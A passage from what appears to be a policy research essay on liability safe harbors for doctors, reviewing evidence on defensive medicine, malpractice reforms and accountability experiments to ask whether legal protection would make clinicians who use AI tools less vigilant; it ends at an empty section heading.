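The best evidence from Maine is about medical care, because doctors can change how they practice without ever facing a lawsuit. The US government funded a study of five of the obstetric guidelines, including those on cesarean delivery when labor stalls and on signs of fetal distress. According to the grant record on Grantome, a website that lists publicly funded research, researchers planned to compare Maine with New Hampshire and Vermont, using hospital discharge data from five years before the guidelines took effect and four years after. They also planned to examine 1,800 medical records and survey obstetricians and hospitals.

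This was a good design, because anything changing childbirth across the region should have shown up in all three states. One weakness was that Vermont passed its own safe harbor law in 1992, though there is no public information about how that program worked or whether doctors noticed it.

The cesarean rate fell among participating doctors in Maine, but Mello and Kachalia report that it fell as much or more in the comparison groups. The same was true of the rates of stalled labor and prolonged pregnancy, two diagnoses that often lead to a cesarean. The safe harbor therefore had no visible effect on any of the three rates.

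The guideline on fetal distress is the exception. Doctors in every group followed it more closely over time, but the improvement was significantly larger among the participants. They were also better at documenting that they had followed the guidelines.

This is the only sign in the Maine data that a safe harbor improved care, and the better documentation makes it harder to interpret. The evaluators relied partly on medical records, so a doctor who only wrote fuller notes might have looked like one who followed the guideline more closely. The economic models also predict fuller notes when protection depends on what a court can see. Even if the doctors did respond to fetal distress differently, the evaluators did not study whether babies were healthier as a result.

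Only 38% of doctors said the project had reduced their malpractice risk, 25% that it had reduced defensive medicine, and 10% that it had reduced cesareans. Only one in five reported changing anything about their practice, and many said they had already been following the guidelines.

If that is true, the Maine results provide little evidence about whether safe harbors make doctors careless or reduce defensive medicine, because a rule that protects doctors for doing what they already do gives them little reason to change.

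GAO did hear of some changes when it telephoned two participating doctors in each specialty. One anesthesiologist said that the guidelines gave him the confidence to tell surgeons that certain tests before an operation were unnecessary, and that he would otherwise have done them. Supporters of safe harbors hope for this effect, but the licensing board had supplied the doctors' names, and GAO cautioned that they were not a random sample. Guidelines from a respected medical society might also have helped him persuade surgeons even if they had offered no legal protection.

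GAO later tried to measure the project's statewide effect on defensive medicine but could not reach a conclusion. Nobody had collected the necessary data on tests and procedures before the project began, and Maine's regulations and insurance payments were changing at the same time.

### Smaller programs in other states

Florida ran a narrower version from 1994 to 1998, covering only cesareans. About 20% of eligible obstetricians joined, far fewer than in Maine, and as of January 1998 no doctor was known to have used the defense. The evaluators recommended more such experiments, but Florida did not renew the program.

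Minnesota's 1992 law was stronger on paper, because it made compliance with a state-approved guideline an absolute defense. Minnesota let the program end and now forbids lawyers from introducing some locally written guidelines as evidence. Kentucky still had a safe harbor in 2016, but only for treating workplace injuries. Doctors who followed an approved guideline were presumed to have met the standard of care.

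A 2010 review for MedPAC listed safe harbors among the less tested malpractice reforms. In 2016, Mello and Kachalia found that experiments with safe harbors had been too limited and too incompletely evaluated to provide reliable evidence for or against them. By contrast, many controlled studies had examined damage caps by then.

### Replaying Oregon's malpractice claims

Oregon never enacted a safe harbor, but researchers there estimated how one would have affected past lawsuits. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which had funded the Maine study under an earlier name, paid for the project. AHRQ's *Carilion Medical Center*, a page of grant summaries, describes the method. Reviewers read the files of closed claims (those settled, dropped or decided in court) from 2002 to 2009. For each claim, they asked whether following a guideline could have prevented the injury and whether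 a safe harbor could have changed the claim's course or outcome.

*Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) found that a safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of 266 claims. Kachalia later co-wrote the review for MedPAC.

Other accounts give the total as 907 claims, which makes the results look quite different. The 266 claims are apparently a subset that reviewers examined more closely, since both totals are reported with the same 133 claims in which a guideline applied. Most of the other counts come from KevinMD (2014), a medical commentary website, and the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Medical Malpractice & Guideline Use* (2015). The table shows each count as a share of both totals.

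| Reviewers' finding | Claims | Share of 266 | Share of 907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guideline applied | 133 | 50% | 15% |
| The doctor had followed it | 68 | 26% | 7% |
| Following it might have prevented the injury | 41 | 15% | 5% |
| Following it might have contributed to the injury | 6 | 2% | 0.7% |
| A safe harbor would have helped the doctor | 3 | 1% | 0.3% |
| A safe harbor might have helped the patient | 14 | 5% | 2% |

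A safe harbor would have helped so few doctors partly because no guideline covered the situations in most claims, even though the reviewers assumed that every guideline in a large national database would qualify. Doctors who had followed an applicable guideline usually won without a safe harbor, because existing law already protected them.

The 14 claims in the last row depend on a rule that, unlike Maine's, lets patients use a guideline to show that the doctor was negligent. Under such a rule, Oregon's doctors would have lost more cases than they gained. But AHRQ reports that 9.5% of the claims would have ended sooner under a safe harbor. A doctor who dreads years of litigation might value that more than a slightly better chance of winning. The project also estimated that a safe harbor would have saved $4 million in Oregon in 2008, not counting the cost of running it.

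The paper's optimistic title comes from the 41 injuries. Doctors had departed from an applicable guideline in 65 claims, and in 41 of these the reviewers thought that following it might have prevented the harm. In one of them, a patient at high risk of blood clots didn't get preventive medication. But the reviewers were estimating the benefit of following guidelines, and a safe harbor produces that benefit only if it persuades doctors to follow them, a condition the paper states.

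The critics' worry has some basis in the six claims where following the guideline might have contributed to the injury. Under a strong safe harbor, those patients could have lost their claims. The published counts don't show whether an attentive doctor could have seen that the guideline was wrong for the patient. If so, vigilance would have mattered most in these cases.

Comparing the 41 with the six can't show that following guidelines prevents far more harm than it causes, because malpractice claims omit the departures that went well. A patient who recovered after a doctor wisely ignored a guideline has no reason to sue. The reviewers also knew that every patient in the sample had been harmed, and knowing the outcome can easily lead people to overrate the importance of a missed step.

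The Oregon project also surveyed more than 2,000 health care providers about a hypothetical safe harbor. 82% agreed that it would make them follow guidelines more closely, and 72% that it would reduce the influence of liability on their decisions. In Maine, where doctors had practiced under a safe harbor, only one in five said that they had changed their practice. The two groups answered different questions, and the Oregon respondents may have been imagining a much broader law. Still, the gap is large enough that surveys about hypothetical protection deserve little weight.

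### Following a guideline through software

*Reducing the Cost of Defensive Medicine* (Emanuel, Spiro and Calsyn 2013), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, used the Oregon figures to support a more ambitious plan to protect doctors. To qualify, doctors would have to document that they had followed evidence-based guidelines, use an approved health records system, and use "clinical decision support," software that applies guidelines to help with diagnosis and treatment. This plan is much closer than Maine's law to a safe harbor for AI users, because the doctor would be acting on advice from software.

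The plan would create a presumption that the guidelines defined the standard of care. A patient could still show that a guideline did not apply to his situation or that the doctor had not followed it. The doctor would therefore still have a legal reason to ask whether the software's advice suited her patient, but less reason to ask whether the guideline itself was sound.

Patients could also use the guidelines to prove negligence, which would make it riskier for a doctor to overrule the software. A doctor who was unsure might accept its advice because that would be easier to defend. The plan tries to limit this problem by requiring that guidelines clearly identify their exceptions and that the organizations that write them review them at least every three years. But none of the three conditions requires the doctor to form her own view before she sees the software's advice, or to record why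 she agrees with it.

Emanuel and colleagues argue that safe harbors would benefit patients because doctors could avoid about 5% of injuries by following guidelines. That figure is the Oregon estimate of what perfect adherence might achieve in a set of malpractice claims. It doesn't measure the effect of a safe harbor or cover patients who never filed a claim.

### Is a guideline safe enough to follow?

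Much of the case for safe harbors is that a doctor can read a guideline before she treats a patient, while a jury decides years later what she should have done. Bovbjerg and Berenson, who are sympathetic but cautious, think a guideline could also help her explain to a patient why a test isn't necessary, and help lawyers turn away weak cases. Mello and Kachalia add that a safe harbor might reassure doctors, and so reduce defensive medicine, even if it never changed the result of a lawsuit.

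A safe harbor can reassure doctors only if they believe it protects them. *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, cites survey evidence that doctors do not trust guidelines to protect them legally. They have some reason to doubt it, since Bovbjerg and Berenson point out that a rebuttable presumption adds little in practice. A patient who sues already needs an expert to testify that the care was negligent. A jury may believe that expert over the guideline, and the doctor would still need an expert of her own.

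A conclusive defense would be more reassuring, but it requires a guideline that clearly separates right from wrong care, which is often impossible in medicine. Bovbjerg and Berenson give the example of a screening test with strong evidence in favor above one age and strong evidence against below another. Between those ages, the evidence may be weak or conflicting, and a precise rule would imply more certainty than the evidence supports. A vague rule would suit more patients but give lawyers more to argue about. Maine's committees mostly kept their guidelines short and simple so that busy doctors could use them, so the guidelines covered very little of medicine.

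Mello and Kachalia warn that medical societies might water down their guidelines if they knew the guidelines could defeat lawsuits. Hall discusses *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, in which a court refused to rely on one set of guidelines because its authors had moved from "disinterested scientific inquiry" into litigation policy.

Some evidence suggests that guidelines protect doctors even without a safe harbor law. Mello and Kachalia cite a small group of obstetrics studies in which doctors who followed guidelines had a lower legal risk. That could be because their patients came to less harm, because the guidelines helped them in court, or because careful doctors are more likely both to follow guidelines and to avoid legal trouble. According to Bovbjerg and Berenson, lawyers already use guidelines against doctors too. Doctors therefore already have legal reasons to follow good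 guidelines, and a safe harbor would mainly strengthen those reasons.

None of this research measured how much attention doctors paid. A doctor who thinks hard about a guideline and decides that it fits will usually leave the same chart entry as one who follows it by habit, and the Maine and Oregon studies would count both as compliant. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find patients for whom the guideline was wrong and compare how often protected and unprotected doctors noticed. Maine's anesthesia records could have provided some of this evidence, because anesthesiologists there were supposed to write down their reasons whenever they departed from a guideline, but the federal evaluators looked only at obstetrics.

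## Defensive medicine studies of what doctors do when liability changes

Maine's safe harbor covered too little of medicine to show how much the threat of a lawsuit affects doctors. Other American laws have reduced that threat far more. Soldiers in military hospitals had no right to sue, three states gave emergency doctors almost complete protection from malpractice suits, and many states capped the damages that juries could award. These laws provide the best evidence on what doctors do when their liability falls, but they are an imperfect guide to safe harbors because they didn't require doctors to follow a protocol in return.

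### Why surveys overstate defensive medicine

Doctors say that fear of lawsuits affects them a great deal. *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, a survey of Israeli doctors, cites an American finding that 93% of high-risk specialists in Pennsylvania practiced defensive medicine. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of US neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered scans solely for defensive purposes, and 66% said they consulted other doctors solely for defensive purposes.

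These answers don't show how many fewer scans doctors would order if they stopped fearing lawsuits. A neurosurgeon who orders a scan may be worried about a lawsuit, a missed tumor, and an anxious patient. If she would have ordered it anyway for the last two reasons, removing the threat of a lawsuit would not change her decision, even though she honestly remembers the scan as defensive. Blaming lawyers is also more comfortable than admitting to ordering tests out of habit or for the income.

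Doctors have a political interest in the answer too. Sage and Underhill (2020) recall in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that when malpractice insurance became scarce or expensive, many medical societies warned that doctors would leave the worst-affected areas unless legislatures restricted lawsuits.

According to the 2019 review *Defensive Medicine*, 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk reported practicing defensive medicine, compared with 64% in the five with the lowest. If doctors were responding to the law, the gap should be much larger. They may be exaggerating, or they may really practice defensively, but out of a general dread that has little to do with their own state's law. Sage and Underhill think doctors' beliefs about liability come mostly from rumors, anecdotes, insurance premiums and political messages. If so, a new safe harbor might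 not reassure doctors until they had heard of it working.

In a natural experiment, researchers find a legal difference that arose for reasons unrelated to patients' medical needs and compare what doctors did under each rule. This avoids relying on doctors' explanations of their own behavior.

### Soldiers who could not sue

In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) found a difference in patients' right to sue within the US Military Health System, which insures military personnel and their families. Active-duty patients could not sue over care from military doctors on a base, but family members and retirees treated in the same hospital could. All patients, including those on active duty, could sue over care in a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

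Military and civilian hospitals differ in ways besides liability, so comparing soldiers treated on and off base would not be enough. Frakes and Gruber used the other patients to measure those differences. The spending figures in this table are made up to show the method.

| Patients | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty soldiers | $9,000 (cannot sue) | $10,000 (can sue) |
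| Family members and retirees | $9,500 (can sue) | $10,000 (can sue) |

In this example, soldiers' care costs 10% less on base than off base. Other patients can sue in both places, yet their care costs 5% less on base too, so only the remaining five percentage points could be due to immunity.

Soldiers who go to civilian hospitals may still be sicker than those who stay on base, so Frakes and Gruber looked at what happened when the military closed some of its hospitals. Soldiers who lived nearby had to switch to civilian hospitals, which gave them the right to sue. Their families also had to change hospitals but could already sue. If soldiers' care became more intensive relative to their families' care after a closure, the right to sue is a likely cause.

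Both methods produced similar estimates. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. The data covered nearly 12 million people insured between 2003 and 2013. Most of the difference was in diagnosis, where patients who could not sue had 22% less testing. The trade publication RevCycleIntelligence reported that the effect was stronger in states without caps on damages for pain and suffering, as one would expect if doctors were responding to the size of the potential damages.

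So defensive medicine is real, but a 5% effect is modest when patients lose the right to sue entirely. The published version of the study reports only "suggestive evidence" of this effect.

Frakes and Gruber found that patients who could not sue did not have measurably more deaths, unplanned returns to the hospital, or safety incidents during their stay. NBER's summary calls these results "not dispositive," with good reason. Soldiers are healthier than most patients, and fewer than 1 in 100 patients in the data died within a year, so an effect on deaths would be hard to detect. A missed cancer might also take longer than a year to kill a patient.

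A more important limitation for the question of carefulness is that military doctors treated soldiers and their families in the same hospitals. A doctor who had learned to check every scan twice, partly because some of her patients could sue, probably didn't stop when the patient was a soldier. The hospital's checklists and staff training also protected everyone. The study is therefore well suited to detecting changes in decisions that doctors make patient by patient, such as whether to order a test, but it would tend to miss a gradual loss of vigilance across a whole hospital.

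### The opposite result in childbirth

Frakes and Gruber later used the same military rules to study childbirth. Mothers who could not sue had more cesareans, according to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of more than 100 findings. There was again no measurable effect on health, including newborn deaths and preventable complications.

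An extra blood test rarely injures anyone, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit has little to lose by ordering it. A cesarean can protect the doctor from the accusation that she waited too long, but the operation can also go wrong, so fear of liability can push her toward it or away from it. Removing that fear gives more weight to her other motives, which might include medical judgment, convenience or payment.

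Studies of other legal reforms are just as divided. Courtemanche and Garuccio count 10 findings that reforms reduced cesareans and other intensive obstetric procedures, 10 that they increased them, and 30 that showed no effect. Two of the studies that separated mothers by risk found that caps on damages reduced cesareans among mothers not at high risk. High-risk mothers often need the operation, so the rate among other mothers is arguably a better test of defensive medicine than the overall rate.

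### Emergency doctors who were nearly immune

Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina gave emergency doctors something close to immunity. To win, patients there must now prove gross negligence, which Texas calls "willful and wanton" negligence, rather than ordinary negligence. Under the usual reading, they must show that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and went ahead anyway.

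*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared these states with nearby states that had not made similar changes. It covered nearly 3.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, most of them 65 or older, between 1997 and 2011. Emergency doctors had said in surveys that scans and hospital admissions were their most common defensive practices, so the study measured both, along with the total charge for each visit.

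Scans and admissions did not fall in any of the three states. Charges fell by 3.6% in Georgia but not in the other two. Only Georgia required stronger proof from patients, so its law may have reassured doctors more. But one positive result out of nine is weak evidence for this explanation, and Waxman and colleagues warn that changes in hospitals' billing practices could have affected charges.

Emergency doctors in Massachusetts had estimated that 30% of their CT scans were defensive. If that was also true in these states and the new laws had removed the motive, scanning should have fallen dramatically. About 22% of patients got a scan before the laws changed, so even a 22% reduction, like the one in military diagnostic testing, would have lowered that share by nearly five percentage points. The margins of error rule out a drop that large in any of the three states.

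Perhaps the doctors didn't trust the new laws. Waxman and colleagues reply that such doctors would have little reason to trust a guideline safe harbor either, since almost any care that a guideline supports would also pass the gross negligence test. This is right as a matter of law, but a doctor might find written guidance that a patient does not need a scan more comforting than a vague promise that only terrible conduct counts. Craswell and Calfee's model also predicts that uncertainty about the standard can cause excessive care, and the new laws replaced one vague standard with another.

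Waxman and colleagues suspect that doctors overestimate how much legal risk motivates them. A safe harbor would not change the other reasons an emergency doctor might order a scan. She is generally cautious, has a scanner nearby, and may find it easier to scan a worried patient than to explain why she won't.

A newer study of emergency care seems to contradict this, but it is weaker evidence than the three-state study on whether changing the law changes care. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* (2023) found that hospitals admitted more patients with lower-risk chest pain in places where malpractice claims were more common. This is a correlation between local rates, and both rates fell between 2008 and 2017. Better assessment of chest pain, for example, could have reduced admissions while claims declined for other reasons.

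### Less testing is not the same as less attention

Waxman and colleagues did not study medical errors or patients' health. An emergency doctor who became less careful after the law changed could have ordered as many scans as before, or even more, because a scan can take the place of a thorough examination. The neurosurgeon survey describes something like this for back pain. Doctors may once have used a patient's history and a physical examination to decide who needed an MRI, but the scan is becoming part of the initial workup.

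The same problem affects the military results. Doctors there may have ordered fewer tests because they thought harder about which patients needed them, or because they cared less about finding out what was wrong. The absence of visible harm favors the first explanation but doesn't prove it. Suppose a radiologist with legal protection orders fewer follow-up scans for spots that an AI program flagged. A researcher who only counted the scans could not tell whether the radiologist was exercising judgment or ignoring the program.

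Injuries are a better measure of attention, though still an indirect one. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospital injuries rose after states capped damages for pain and suffering, compared with other states. The study used a set of federal measures of preventable harm. The Jotwell review of an earlier version lists the states with new caps as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina.

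The increase in injuries was small but fairly consistent. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed an earlier version of the study in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* and reported that the share of patients with any of the injuries rose by 0.16 percentage points, or about one more patient in every 600. Injuries to mothers rose by 7% in one type of vaginal delivery. In 62 of the 93 statistical models for non-fatal injuries outside childbirth, the caps were associated with more harm. Most of the models for deaths showed no effect.

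Three of these states, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina, are also in the emergency care study, and they adopted the caps in the same laws that protected emergency doctors. So the laws that did not reduce scanning may have led to more injuries elsewhere in the hospital. Critics of safe harbors would expect this combination of unchanged testing and less careful treatment.

Complications could become more common without anyone becoming careless. If doctors admit fewer borderline patients once they are less afraid of lawsuits, the patients they do admit will be sicker on average. But Waxman and colleagues found no drop in admissions from emergency departments in the three states, at least among Medicare patients, which makes this explanation less likely there. The possibility that something else changed in the five states around the same time is harder to dismiss.

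Even if the caps did cause the injuries, hospitals, rather than doctors, may have become less careful. Mello and colleagues note that insurers usually base a hospital's premiums partly on its past claims, but rarely do this for individual doctors. A cap may therefore have given hospitals a stronger financial reason to cut back on safety than it gave doctors to pay less attention. This is a reason to be especially wary of shielding AI deployers from liability. A hospital that no longer pays for an AI program's mistakes has less reason to monitor the program's error rate, and a radiologist can't easily monitor it on her own.

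### Why most studies of liability and quality find nothing

Zabinski and Black's result is unusual. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability generally was not associated with better care. Fifteen of the 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth found no evidence that liability saved lives. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a benefit. The reviewers found no obvious flaw in Zabinski and Black's work to explain the difference, apart from its narrow focus on damage caps.

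There are several possible reasons why the threat of a lawsuit might not make doctors more careful. Most patients harmed by negligence never file a claim, and many claims that are filed have little merit, so doctors don't see lawsuits as a fair judgment of their work. Insurance also pays nearly all of the damages. Finally, some errors are momentary lapses, which a threat can't prevent because nobody chooses them.

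This last reason applies only partly to AI. If a radiologist looks carefully at a scan and still misses the tumor, fear of a lawsuit would probably not have helped her. But she chooses whether to examine the scan before accepting the program's answer, and a safe harbor could easily affect that choice.

Sage and Underhill accept the review's main conclusion but think its methods could have hidden some effects of liability. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included malpractice claims, their cost, or insurance premiums, all of which can rise because care is bad. If liability improves care but bad care also attracts lawsuits, the two effects may cancel out in the data. The review also combined these studies with studies of subtle legal changes that many doctors may never have heard of, which could bias the overall result toward finding no effect.

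The medical literature also offers some support for the view that safe harbors make users more careful. Doctors care about their patients and reputations, and enjoy being good at their work. In an editorial, Sage and Underhill warn that legal threats may crowd out these motives. If so, less liability could leave doctors more careful, although the editorial doesn't present direct evidence of this in malpractice.

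One study in the review came closer than most to measuring how doctors treat their patients. Emergency doctors' patient experience scores rose by about 6.5 percentile points after someone filed a claim against them. Being sued may have made them more attentive, or just more polite. The estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from under one point to more than 12.

Courtemanche and Garuccio view damage caps more favorably in their review, concluding that caps reduce malpractice risk and the amount of care, except in diagnosis and childbirth, without generally harming patients. If patients receive less care and do just as well, the missing care was probably defensive. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from limits on malpractice damages, supported the research.

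The review's own tables are somewhat less reassuring about injuries. For care outside childbirth, the stronger studies of damage caps found more deaths from medical or surgical complications and, in Zabinski and Black's study, more non-fatal injuries. The improvements were in accidental deaths outside traffic, which may depend more on how many doctors work in a state than on how closely they pay attention. If caps made doctors careless, the effect should appear first in complications. The review also notes that a finding of no effect can mean that a study was too imprecise to detect one. It mentions declining "physician focus or effort" as a possible result of reform in childbirth care, but none of the studies measured this directly.

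### When the law changes what it expects

The studies so far concern how much liability doctors face. A safe harbor also specifies what they should do, and the best evidence on whether doctors follow such guidance comes from a change in the standard of care.

American courts once judged doctors by the customs of their own area, but many states later switched to a national standard. The switch made a decision not to operate easier to defend in areas where surgeons operated more often than average, and harder to defend where they operated less often. If doctors follow the content of the law, surgery rates should therefore fall in the high-surgery areas and rise in the low-surgery ones. A general increase or decrease in fear of lawsuits would not easily explain both changes.

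Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found that after states adopted national standards, local surgery rates moved toward the national rate, especially in rural counties. In a 2013 article on the same legal change, Frakes estimated that the gap between state and national rates for various treatments and tests shrank by 30% to 50%, with no change in patients' health.

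Some of this change may have happened because different doctors moved in. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* examines whether doctors prefer to work where the law favors the kind of medicine they already practice. A surgeon who trained in a high-surgery region might have avoided a low-surgery state until it adopted the national standard. The law would then have changed the care provided in that state without changing how any doctor practiced.

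In Maine, by contrast, few doctors reported changing their practice, even though the guidelines there were far more specific than "national custom." One reason may be that the national standard applied to every doctor and every kind of care, and patients could use it against a doctor who departed from it. This suggests that a safe harbor that only protects users will change their behavior less than a standard that can also count against them, although that kind of standard discourages justified departures too.

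Better standards may also improve care. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs that quality improved when the law began to require better care than local doctors had been providing. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the gains, which included fewer injuries to mothers, appeared only in areas where quality had been low. Mello and colleagues list Frakes and Jena's study as showing no benefit from liability, apparently because they considered its results for damage caps and similar reforms, not for the change in standards.

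Frakes and Jena found no sign that quality fell where the new standard arguably allowed worse care than the old one, which is encouraging for supporters of safe harbors. In Shavell's model, parties who exceed a required standard because they fear liability should drop back to it once that fear is gone. Doctors in these states don't seem to have done so, perhaps because they had good habits or cared about their patients. But they could still be sued for falling below the new standard, and hospital discharge records would not reveal a small loss of attention.

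None of these studies can show whether doctors followed the national standard thoughtfully. A surgeon might have operated less because the new standard made her reconsider which patients needed surgery, or because she wanted her numbers to look normal. A protocol for AI users could likewise change what they do without making them any better at noticing when it is wrong.

### From immunity to conditional protection

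Immunity from liability removes a doctor's legal reason to order unnecessary tests without creating a new reason to order anything else. A safe harbor protects doctors who follow its protocol, so its effect on testing depends on what that protocol requires.

Suppose an AI program flags a small spot on a scan, and the radiologist thinks it is harmless. If she were immune from liability, she could leave it alone. If the safe harbor required a follow-up scan for every flag, she would have to order one to keep her protection, and she might order more scans than she does under ordinary negligence law. A protocol that clearly exempted such spots from follow-up could lead her to order fewer, and might reassure her more than the gross negligence laws reassured emergency doctors. The 5% reduction in military hospitals is therefore a poor estimate of what a safe harbor for AI would save.

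The military findings are more useful as evidence against the fear that doctors will stop caring about patients who can't sue them. Doctors treated soldiers somewhat less intensively, but there is no evidence of neglect. This makes it less likely that a radiologist would become indifferent to her patients just because a safe harbor protected her.

A radiologist who uses AI could become less vigilant for other reasons, though. Unlike immunity, a safe harbor requires proof of compliance, and the paperwork can take time away from the scan. Military doctors also had to reach a diagnosis themselves, whether or not the patient could sue. A radiologist can accept an AI program's answer in seconds, so legal protection might tempt her to skip work that military doctors couldn't easily avoid.

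## Experiments on accountability and reliance on automated advice

Hospital records rarely show whether a doctor examined an AI program's answer or just accepted it. Experimenters can test this by making some of the automated advice wrong and counting how many people follow it. They can also vary what people are held accountable for, which makes the experiments more relevant to what a safe harbor would do.

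### Answering for the right thing

The classic experiment is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, psychologists who studied cockpit automation. Students flew simulated flights on NASA software. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes the task. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press certain buttons when the plane passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were, so students could check the aid by looking at another part of the screen.

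In one experiment in the NASA report, 80 students faced 100 events each, and half of the students had the aid. The aid failed to mention six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students who had it followed about four of them on average.

Unlike the biased users in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, these students underestimated the aid. They guessed it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so overconfidence doesn't explain why they relied on it instead of looking for themselves. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so taking it away wouldn't have improved their performance.

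In the 2000 experiment, groups of students expected to be held accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they tracked the target. Another group did not expect to be held accountable for anything. Students who expected to be accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer bad instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit.

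Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict this. A safe harbor also changes what a radiologist is accountable for. If it requires only that she run the program and sign the report, she is in much the same position as a student held accountable for tracking.

Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of planes with computerized cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the fact, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. But it fits the hope that professional conscience can partly substitute for the law. The results also suggest that an experimenter can't add much to the accountability working pilots already feel.

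### When having to answer makes people think

Beck (2017), a journalist, asked the psychologist Philip Tetlock when accountability makes people decide more carefully. Tetlock replied that it almost always influences decisions, "but it's not always good." Beck reports that in Tetlock's research, only specialized and carefully crafted forms of accountability improved people's thinking.

Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, review the demanding conditions under which accountability improves judgment, a topic they also reviewed in 1999. People think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, want accuracy, and care more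 about the decision process than the outcome.

The first two conditions matter most for a safe harbor. People who learn only afterward that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they did. People who know what the audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. A radiologist facing ordinary negligence law has to guess how a jury would judge her reading, so she has some reason to think of objections in advance. A safe harbor tells her exactly what her audience will accept. That is fine if she has to explain why she agreed with the program about this patient, but not if she only has to complete a checklist.

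Malpractice law meets some of the other conditions poorly. Jurors are not well informed about radiology, and they hear the case only because something went wrong, which makes it hard for them to ignore the outcome. A reasonable psychological argument for a safe harbor is therefore that it might improve the radiologist's thinking by moving her from outcome accountability (having to answer for how a decision turned out) toward process accountability (having to justify how she made it).

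Sluga's dissertation *Hour of Judgment* asks whether the better form of accountability depends on the task, and there is evidence that it does. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) asked people to predict outcomes from several clues. Process accountability led to better predictions than outcome accountability when each clue simply added to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Medicine involves both kinds of task. A small spot on a scan may be unimportant in most patients but alarming in a smoker with a persistent cough, and a doctor who works through a list one item at a time could miss the combination.

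Changing conditions are a further problem for process accountability. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for accuracy gave forecasters a reason to drop methods that had stopped working. Those held accountable for their process were better at sharing what they knew, and accountability for both combined some of the advantages. An AI protocol can become outdated just as a fixed forecasting method can, because the developer may update the program several times before anyone revises the protocol.

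In these experiments, process accountability also required participants to explain their reasoning to someone. Safe harbors usually require users to prove that they followed certain steps, which takes much less thought. The research therefore supports safe harbors only to the extent that they require users to justify their decisions.

### What wrong advice does to trained readers

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gave striking evidence of automation bias in medicine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and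 from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without the help of a real AI model. They made 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help and corrected 477 of their own mistakes. The model was wrong in only 120 readings, but in 93 of these the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer.

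In 81 of the 93, however, the pathologist had also made a mistake without the model. Only 12 were clear cases of a pathologist dropping a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. Those 12 are just 0.2% of all the readings, but pathologists were right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong, so they dropped at least three in ten of the correct diagnoses it contradicted. The model did far more good than harm because it was rarely wrong, but pathologists were not very reliable at catching its mistakes.

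The balance was worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated whether tumor cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI help, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. They wrongly switched in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure did seem to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The 7% is not comparable with the 0.2% in the lung trial, because both depend on how often the AI was wrong.

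Users who reject good advice can also harm patients. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent evidence, even though both were based on the same image. Giving them more information about the patient did help.

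*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sensibly concludes that any test of AI users should measure both how often they catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. A radiologist who overruled every answer would catch all of the program's mistakes but would be useless, because they would also reject every correct answer. Similarly, a safe harbor that makes radiologists more suspicious of AI in general could increase the number of errors they overrule without making them more vigilant.

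### Changing what a mistake costs

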